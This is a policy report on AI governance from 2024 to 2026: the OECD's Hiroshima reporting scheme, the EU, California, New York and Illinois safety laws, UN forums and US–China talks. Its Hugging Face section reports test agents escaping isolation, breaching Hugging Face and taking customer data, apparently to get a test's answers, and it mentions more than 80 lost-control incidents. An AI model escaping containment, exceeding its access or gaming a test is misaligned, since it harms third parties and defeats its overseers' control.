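The G7 slowly kept its promise to monitor how companies apply its Hiroshima AI code. Its ministers took this up in their Trento Declaration of March 2024, and the OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had committed to take part, with a first deadline of 15 April. The OECD published reports from 12 of them by 23 April and from the last, Amazon, on 31 October. All 13 did what they had promised, which is a better record than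 that of the Seoul signatories. However, filling in a questionnaire is a much smaller task than writing a safety framework.

### What companies have to answer

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven parts.

| Part | Questions | Example of what a company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How it tests whether a model is ready to leave development |
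| Managing risks and security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Which test results it publishes |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 2 | Whether it uses watermarks |
| Safety research | 4 | What research it funds |
| Benefits to society | 4 | Its support for AI education |

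The answers are almost entirely free text. A company must confirm that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

OpenAI answered the part on risk at length in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). To explain how it classifies risks, the company referred to its safety framework. A model with "high" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them before further development. Readers can confirm that the framework contains these levels, but they cannot see the internal scorecards that OpenAI mentions, and OpenAI alone decides what is sufficient. The OECD published the report on the day that OpenAI revised the framework, and OpenAI did not specify which version it meant.

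OpenAI gave more detail on testing. It reported that more than 100 outside experts from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, had tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch. The supporting link leads to OpenAI's own account of the model, so it does not independently confirm the claim. OpenAI also wrote that METR and Apollo Research, another independent testing organisation, had examined its o1 model. That is better evidence, because either organisation could contradict OpenAI.

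When asked about measurements, OpenAI named several ways it measures risk, such as how often its systems flag a model's output, but gave no results, so readers can't tell from its answer how risky its models are.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) provides even less information by itself. Of its eight answers on identifying risk, seven refer the reader to Anthropic's Transparency Hub and the other is "yes". The Hub may well contain good answers, but Anthropic can edit it at any time, so someone who follows the reference in 2026 cannot be sure of seeing what the company reported in April 2025.

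### Who reported and who did not

The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Most of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and probably recruited French companies. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom appears in either year, although both are G7 members and the OECD developed the questionnaire under Italy's presidency.

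Meta, xAI and Mistral have never reported. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek cannot report, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI or has adopted the OECD's AI principles. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of them is on the OECD's list, so the public has no reports under the scheme from some of the developers that raise the most concern.

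Many of the organisations on the list do not build frontier models. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school, which has reported twice. Their reports may be useful to customers or students, but a rising number of reports is a poor measure of progress on frontier safety.

### What the reports showed

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Watermarks and similar ways to trace AI-generated content were still rare outside some large firms. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants also found that preparing a report improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff.

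The OECD (2025) announced in a press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It based this on the companies' own descriptions, which it had not verified, so it would have been safer to write that the companies report taking such steps.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They read the first 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the scheme. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. This variation makes it hard to compare companies. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or scores.

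Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail and relied on documents they had already published, even though they had the resources to answer in the most detail. This suggests the scheme had little additional effect on the leading developers. It probably did more for smaller firms and telecoms companies that had never written down in one place how they manage AI.

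### The update of May 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The form is simpler and has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI. It also covers AI agents, and companies can link their answers to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. These changes address valid complaints, since a firm that buys its AI from someone else could say little about training data.

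The changes the OECD (2026) announced include no outside check on companies' answers. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had reviewed, and what the auditor found. The T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, had called for common risk indicators and peer review in *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026). The OECD instead concentrated on attracting more participants, particularly small and medium-sized firms.

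At the launch, the OECD named about 55 organisations that had pledged to report using the new version. Around 20 of them had a 2026 report on its website by 19 November:

20 / 55 ≈ 36 percent

Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank were among the companies that had pledged to publish a report but had not yet done so. The pledge had no firm deadline, although the OECD had encouraged companies to report by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. Some companies may still be preparing their reports.

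### Who checks the answers

The scheme does well on the first three of the five questions and poorly on the last two.

| Question | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|
| Who owes the act? | Each organisation that chooses to take part |
| What is the act? | Answer every question, for publication in full |
| By when? | At least once every 12 months |
| Who checks? | The OECD checks eligibility, completeness and working links |
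| What follows if the party does not do it? | The OECD may remove the organisation from its list of participants |

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that OECD staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A company can meet the requirements by answering every question vaguely, as long as its links work. The OECD does not grade reports or send weak ones back for improvement.

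The OECD's one potentially serious power is that it may delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that was "not in line with" its report. But nobody has the job of looking for such cases. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it tests unreleased models in environments with restricted access and monitoring. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, it would have been reasonable to ask whether that answer was still accurate. The OECD can request more information, but the rules do not require it to.

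The yearly reporting deadline seems to be loosely enforced. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not published a new report by 19 November 2026, more than a year after their last one. Their old reports were still on the OECD's website. After the OpenAI and Anthropic reports of April 2025, the OECD published no new reports from either company until 2 October 2026, when it put 31 reports online at once.

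### The Évian summit of June 2026

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. On the last day they had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts this as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and company representatives, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

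The other leaders had an urgent reason to attend because Anthropic had just shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, without notice, on the US government's order. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how this brought the other members' dependence on American AI to the centre of the talks. Their immediate concern was access to the best models, which a questionnaire about risk management does not secure.

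Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. President Trump and his officials discussed a similar US-led effort, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The meeting produced no binding commitments, as The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports.

The leaders at Évian adopted nine declarations, and child safety was the most developed of the AI topics. They also agreed to "common standards" for assessing AI models and to impartial evaluations. Bitter considers the summit's digital commitments more substantial than those of earlier summits, but the passages Bitter quotes on AI models do not set a date or specify who will write the standards.

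*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. Less than three weeks earlier, the G7's digital ministers had welcomed the revised questionnaire, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. The scheme continued despite the omission, with most of the 2026 reports appearing in October. But the leaders met the companies' chief executives at the summit and could have asked Meta and Mistral, which were both there, to submit a report.

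### Should G7 standards be enforceable?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued two weeks later in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the G7 should accept the companies' offer but change it. He reasons that different rules in each country would split the companies' market, so they have a good commercial reason to seek common standards, and governments can ask for something in return.

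Technical standards mostly settle how products work together. Wheeler also wants standards for how companies behave, such as giving other developers fair access to models and computing power, with audits to check compliance. Governments and civil society would help write the standards, and companies would have to follow them, since Wheeler argues that voluntary compliance makes the result "only a suggestion, not a standard".

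Wheeler's models come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. The Basel Committee writes standards for how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Central bankers from a group slightly larger than the G7 founded the committee in 1974, though Wheeler credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 crisis. The earlier date weakens the comparison a little, because the committee had decades of practice before it wrote its post-crisis rules.

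Both examples show that an international body's informal rules can become binding in practice without a treaty. But they would be hard to copy for AI. The task force puts pressure on countries, and most leading AI companies are in the United States, which the other G7 members could hardly blacklist. The Basel approach would need the US government to enforce the standards at home. Bank capital is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, which even careful government testers can score differently. Most of Wheeler's examples concern competition, so his standards could do little about severe risks even if fully enforced.

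Supporters of voluntary reporting fear that enforcement would make companies disclose less. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article based on interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, explains that rankings could discourage participation and reward companies for looking good. A company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. Loose rules also let very different organisations take part, and companies may learn from one another's reports.

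The worry about honesty is a reasonable argument against grading companies on how many problems they admit, but a weaker one against checking facts. The OECD could ask each company for evidence of a few factual statements in its report and publish which ones it could confirm, without ranking anyone. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* proposed a council of governments, companies and outside experts to review the reports, and that council could do this checking. Governments could also favour companies with good reports when they buy AI, as Bogen and colleagues suggest.

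The fear of driving companies away also matters less for companies that already do not report. Meta and xAI did not report even though nobody scored or checked the answers. Milder rules are unlikely to change that, though a large government contract that required a report might.

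## Safety frameworks become legal duties, 2025 and 2026

The EU, South Korea and three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to manage severe risks, in most cases under a written framework like those companies promised in Seoul. The laws are firmer than the Seoul text on publishing a framework, explaining changes to it and reporting incidents. But California and New York left out the most demanding promise, to stop if a model cannot be made safe enough. The Seoul summit had a traceable but fairly modest influence on these laws.

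### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

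Companies that sign this chapter agree to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to define measurable levels of risk, to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (interface, 2025) contrasts the code with the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process, because a company that ignores the Act risks fines and restrictions on selling its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

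California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that amount of computing. Under the text in State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must:

- publish a framework, follow it and review it every year;
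- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the same office;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their framework.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also protect employees who report such risks.

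New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with much higher fines than California's, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and that a new office in its financial regulator can write detailed rules.

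| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured | $1 million per violation |
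| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, a fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law in early July 2026. Its law is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits and frameworks become compulsory only in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state.

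South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling incidents and report to the science ministry. These duties resemble California's, but companies do not have to publish a framework. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

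### From a Seoul promise to a legal clause

The central promise made in Seoul, to publish a safety framework, has a close counterpart in the EU code and in both older state laws.

| Text | Wording on the framework | Change from Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | – |
| EU code, second draft | Adopt and implement a framework and make it "available to the AI Office" | Stricter, because a regulator reads it; weaker, because the public may not |
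| California, SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework | Stricter, because breaking one's own framework is illegal |
| New York, RAISE Act | "implement, publish, and adhere to frameworks", in a law firm's summary | Much the same as California |

The EU wording comes from *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), which discussed the draft alongside the Seoul commitments. The New York summary comes from Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026).

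SB 53 is also stricter about changes. In Seoul, companies promised to explain changes to their approach "through public updates" but set no deadline. California gives them 30 days to publish any material change and a justification for it. If that rule had applied in 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind would probably have had to justify the thresholds and promises they removed.

Other parts of the Seoul text became weaker in SB 53. Companies had promised to define the point at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable", in a way that made it possible to assess whether a model had passed it. SB 53 requires them to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk", but not to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable.

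SB 53 omits the promise not to develop or deploy a model that stays above the threshold. It only requires a company to explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. In 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EU code, by contrast, keeps a duty to hold back models with unacceptable risks, although the company makes the first judgment about which risks are acceptable.

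SB 53 can still make a promise to stop development enforceable if a company puts one in its own framework. But the company can avoid the duty by deleting the promise and publishing a reason. A lawyer advising a developer would now have good grounds to replace "we will" with "we may", so the law could make frameworks both more reliable and less ambitious. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework in August 2026, when its Astra model seemed to have reached a level that called for halting development, is the kind of case that would test the clause on changing frameworks.

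SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. Eight have a fairly clear counterpart in the Seoul text, including thresholds, security for unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. The other two are additions: responding to incidents and managing the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around its developer's oversight. SB 53 also adds protection for whistleblowers, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in the Seoul commitments or the RAISE Act.

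The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the provisions that legislators weakened or removed to meet objections. They dropped independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and no longer required companies to publish their assessments of models used internally. Business groups still objected that $1 million was too much for what might be a paperwork error. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law's emphasis on disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. That is a reasonable first step if legislators do return to the subject, as Illinois did with audits.

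### How much of this came from Seoul

The clearest evidence of the Seoul summit's influence is in New York. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly, said the bill largely tried to replicate what companies had promised the Biden White House and the summit, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised," he added. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores also argued that the bill was needed because companies had broken voluntary commitments and undercut one another on safety to release models faster.

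The AI Alliance, an association whose members include IBM and Meta, opposed the bill, arguing that it would add bureaucracy without clear standards. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier. They may have had fair objections to the drafting, but if they intended to keep their commitments, they had little to lose from making them law.

Bores was describing the June 2025 bill, however, and Hochul then had it rewritten to follow California's law, SB 53. Much of the wording in New York's final text therefore comes from SB 53, which has a weaker link to Seoul.

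SB 53 does not mention the summit. According to its opening findings, developers have made frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them report enough. The Assembly committee names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and a report by the governor's expert group as the bill's inspirations. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", without specifying which ones. The supporters' letter in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) is equally general.

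The expert group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) provides an indirect link. It cites the Seoul commitments on public transparency, safety practices and the security of model weights, and concludes that existing approaches, including those commitments, do not fully address what the public needs to know.

The Bletchley summit's influence is more visible in the wording of SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues draw directly on the International AI Safety Report, which the summit commissioned, for the categories of malicious use and malfunction and for the warning about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53's findings list the same two categories and three dangers in the same order.

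Some people also worked on more than one of these texts. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU safety chapter and reviewed a draft of the California report. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another EU group and helped write the California report. Given this overlap, similar clauses could have reached all three places without any legislator consulting the Seoul text.

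Company practice is a strong rival explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks with thresholds and safeguards in 2023, and the summit's participants and the legislators could both have copied them. The dates also count against a large role for Seoul, because Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit. When the bill passed the Assembly that August, his office described it as codifying what the largest companies had volunteered to do.

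EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their promises in Seoul. The summit therefore cannot have caused the Act's duty to manage systemic risk. It may have helped shape the code of practice, because the Act directs the code's drafters to consider international approaches, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that they considered both those and industry practice. South Korea's parliament had also debated AI bills for years before its government co-hosted the summit.

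Some version of these laws would probably exist without the Seoul summit, but the summit made them easier to pass. It showed that many companies considered a framework feasible, and it gave legislators a written promise to compare with the companies' conduct. The EU code later served the same purpose. *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, from Senator Andrew Gounardes's office, uses the EU rules to argue for the RAISE Act.

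Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The Seoul promises were vulnerable to this pressure from the start, and a rule that applies to every large developer at least reduces it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when its AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

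SB 53 was already in force, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under it. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, none of which occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it.

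OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a hacking test and did what such a test calls for. The state could reply that the test was meant to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not escape from it. The state would also have to show that the agents had used deception, since simply breaking through a barrier might not count.

If the fourth definition applied, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of the reports in 2027, without naming companies.

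New York's 72-hour reporting rule had not taken effect. The EU code, which OpenAI signed, requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is debatable whether this applies to experimental models that a company has not put on the European market. So an incident that OpenAI called unprecedented may have fallen outside every reporting duty then in force. California's legislators had narrowed their law's definitions in the final amendments, so some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. Regulators would want to hear about near misses, and aviation authorities have collected reports of them for decades.

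### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had disclosed only 27.

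OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit invokes California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. Both are much older than SB 53, which neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions. The choice makes sense because SB 53 provides only for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. Alleging unfair or fraudulent conduct also avoids the dispute over what counts as a critical safety incident.

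The fines themselves could be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer OpenAI misled.

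Enforcement of the new laws has otherwise barely begun. The European Commission gained its powers to demand information and recall models only in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need only eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out SB 53, which covers companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

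The break-in happened even though OpenAI had published one of the two best-rated frameworks. This shows that a company with a detailed framework can still have a serious loss of control, and that publishing one is poor evidence that a company's testing is safe. One incident can't establish that frameworks are useless, because it gives no rate to compare with companies that have no framework, and those companies may disclose less when something goes wrong. The incident also doesn't show whether OpenAI's framework was too weak or its staff failed to follow it. The difference matters in California, where failing to follow a framework is illegal but writing a weak one is mostly legal.

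In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, state law sponsors Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification, until safety research catches up. They presented it as an addition to legislation. They asked for a voluntary agreement because their laws, though binding, contain no power to slow companies down.

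### Governments that have not legislated

The United Kingdom started the summit series but has no comparable law. Labour promised compulsory testing in 2023, yet in late November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that a British bill should wait for international principles, which he hopes to agree as the Manchester Compact. Common principles would spare companies from conflicting rules, but waiting for them risks delay. Governments have discussed shared risk thresholds since May 2024 without agreeing on any, while California passed SB 53 within a year of vetoing its predecessor. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies, and India relies on voluntary guidelines.

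The US government has no equivalent of SB 53 and has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to call for a federal law overriding them. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that same month.

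A federal law could cancel these duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's. One national standard would be simpler for developers, and it would protect the public just as well if it kept the duties to publish, comply and report. If a federal law removed these duties without replacing them, American companies would return to the position they were in after the Seoul summit, but with frameworks that contain weaker commitments to stop than they did then.

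## The UN, the US–China talks and the G20 in 2026

California's incident reports go to a state office, although an AI model that escapes from a test can attack computers in any country. In 2026 governments discussed advanced AI in three forums outside the summit series: the United Nations, a new dialogue between the United States and China, and the G20. By early December these discussions had committed governments to little beyond more meetings and reports. The main exception was a promise by the United States and China, with no deadline, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

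### All 193 governments in Geneva

The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it had promised in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. That is more than twice the 90 countries that supported the New Delhi Declaration, but governments could attend the Dialogue without agreeing to anything.

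The organisers held six months of consultations beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use and regulate AI.

Respondents to a UN consultation are self-selected, so these rankings are a poor guide to world opinion. But the split fits the outcome in New Delhi, where governments concentrated on access and left out severe risks. A government with no frontier developer in its country gains more from a trained civil service than from rules for such companies. The two aims also overlap. Kenya, for example, has no recorded test runs in the AI safety institutes' joint exercises, and more computing power and staff would let it check foreign results itself.

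Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes in Geneva. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, emphasised adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a child safety pledge and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The energy target is precise, but it will become a commitment only if the companies that run data centres accept it.

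The Geneva session did not oblige any government to test a model, report an incident or restrain a company. Two weeks later, at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts were still optimistic. More than one thought the session was the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and were unsure where it could lead, partly because the UN's leadership is changing. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

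### A scientific panel that makes no recommendations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its preliminary report at the same session. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Their main warning is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

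According to the panel, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Ten months separate the first session of the Global Dialogue from the second. If the trend continues, the capacity of AI agents will grow over that period by a factor of between

2<sup>10/7</sup> ≈ 2.7 and 2<sup>10/4</sup> ≈ 5.7

Diplomats in New York will therefore discuss noticeably more capable AI systems than diplomats did in Geneva, and they will probably have no new rules for those systems.

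The panel also reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The other 191 UN members share the remaining 10 percent. A UN agreement that both countries ignored would therefore not cover most of the hardware that frontier AI depends on.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that advice would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. Governments had imposed the same limit on the International AI Safety Report, but here the scientists chose it themselves. The choice is defensible because, if the panel had recommended compulsory testing, a government opposed to it could have dismissed the findings along with the advice. The UN's climate panel also avoids telling governments which policies to adopt, and its reports have still informed decades of negotiations.

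There are no such negotiations on AI for the evidence to inform. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and nobody there is responsible for turning findings into proposals, so the panel's own warning about late evidence has not been addressed.

The panel has a three-year mandate, and its next annual report will inform the New York session. Before then it plans shorter briefs, including one on how well governance instruments work. That brief could be useful even without recommendations. For instance, it could list which AI commitments governments and companies have kept. Such a list would be purely factual, and no summit host has produced one.

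### How Washington and Beijing agreed to talk

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. But the conversation turned to politics and trade, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

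The talks restarted when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

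Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed an agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but it did not mention a protocol. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China had given no time frame and that the United States had not issued a similar statement.

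MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software. No Chinese organisation received the model, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, one company's model did more to bring the two governments together than the four AI summits both had attended.

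In July, Asia Times quoted Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, who predicted that the next leaders' meeting would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because Washington would not give China the access to technology it wanted.

### What the leaders agreed in September

In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the month's trade talks also included what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations.

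Xi then spent three days in Washington, and on 26 September both governments confirmed that they would create the incident channel. The leaders also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

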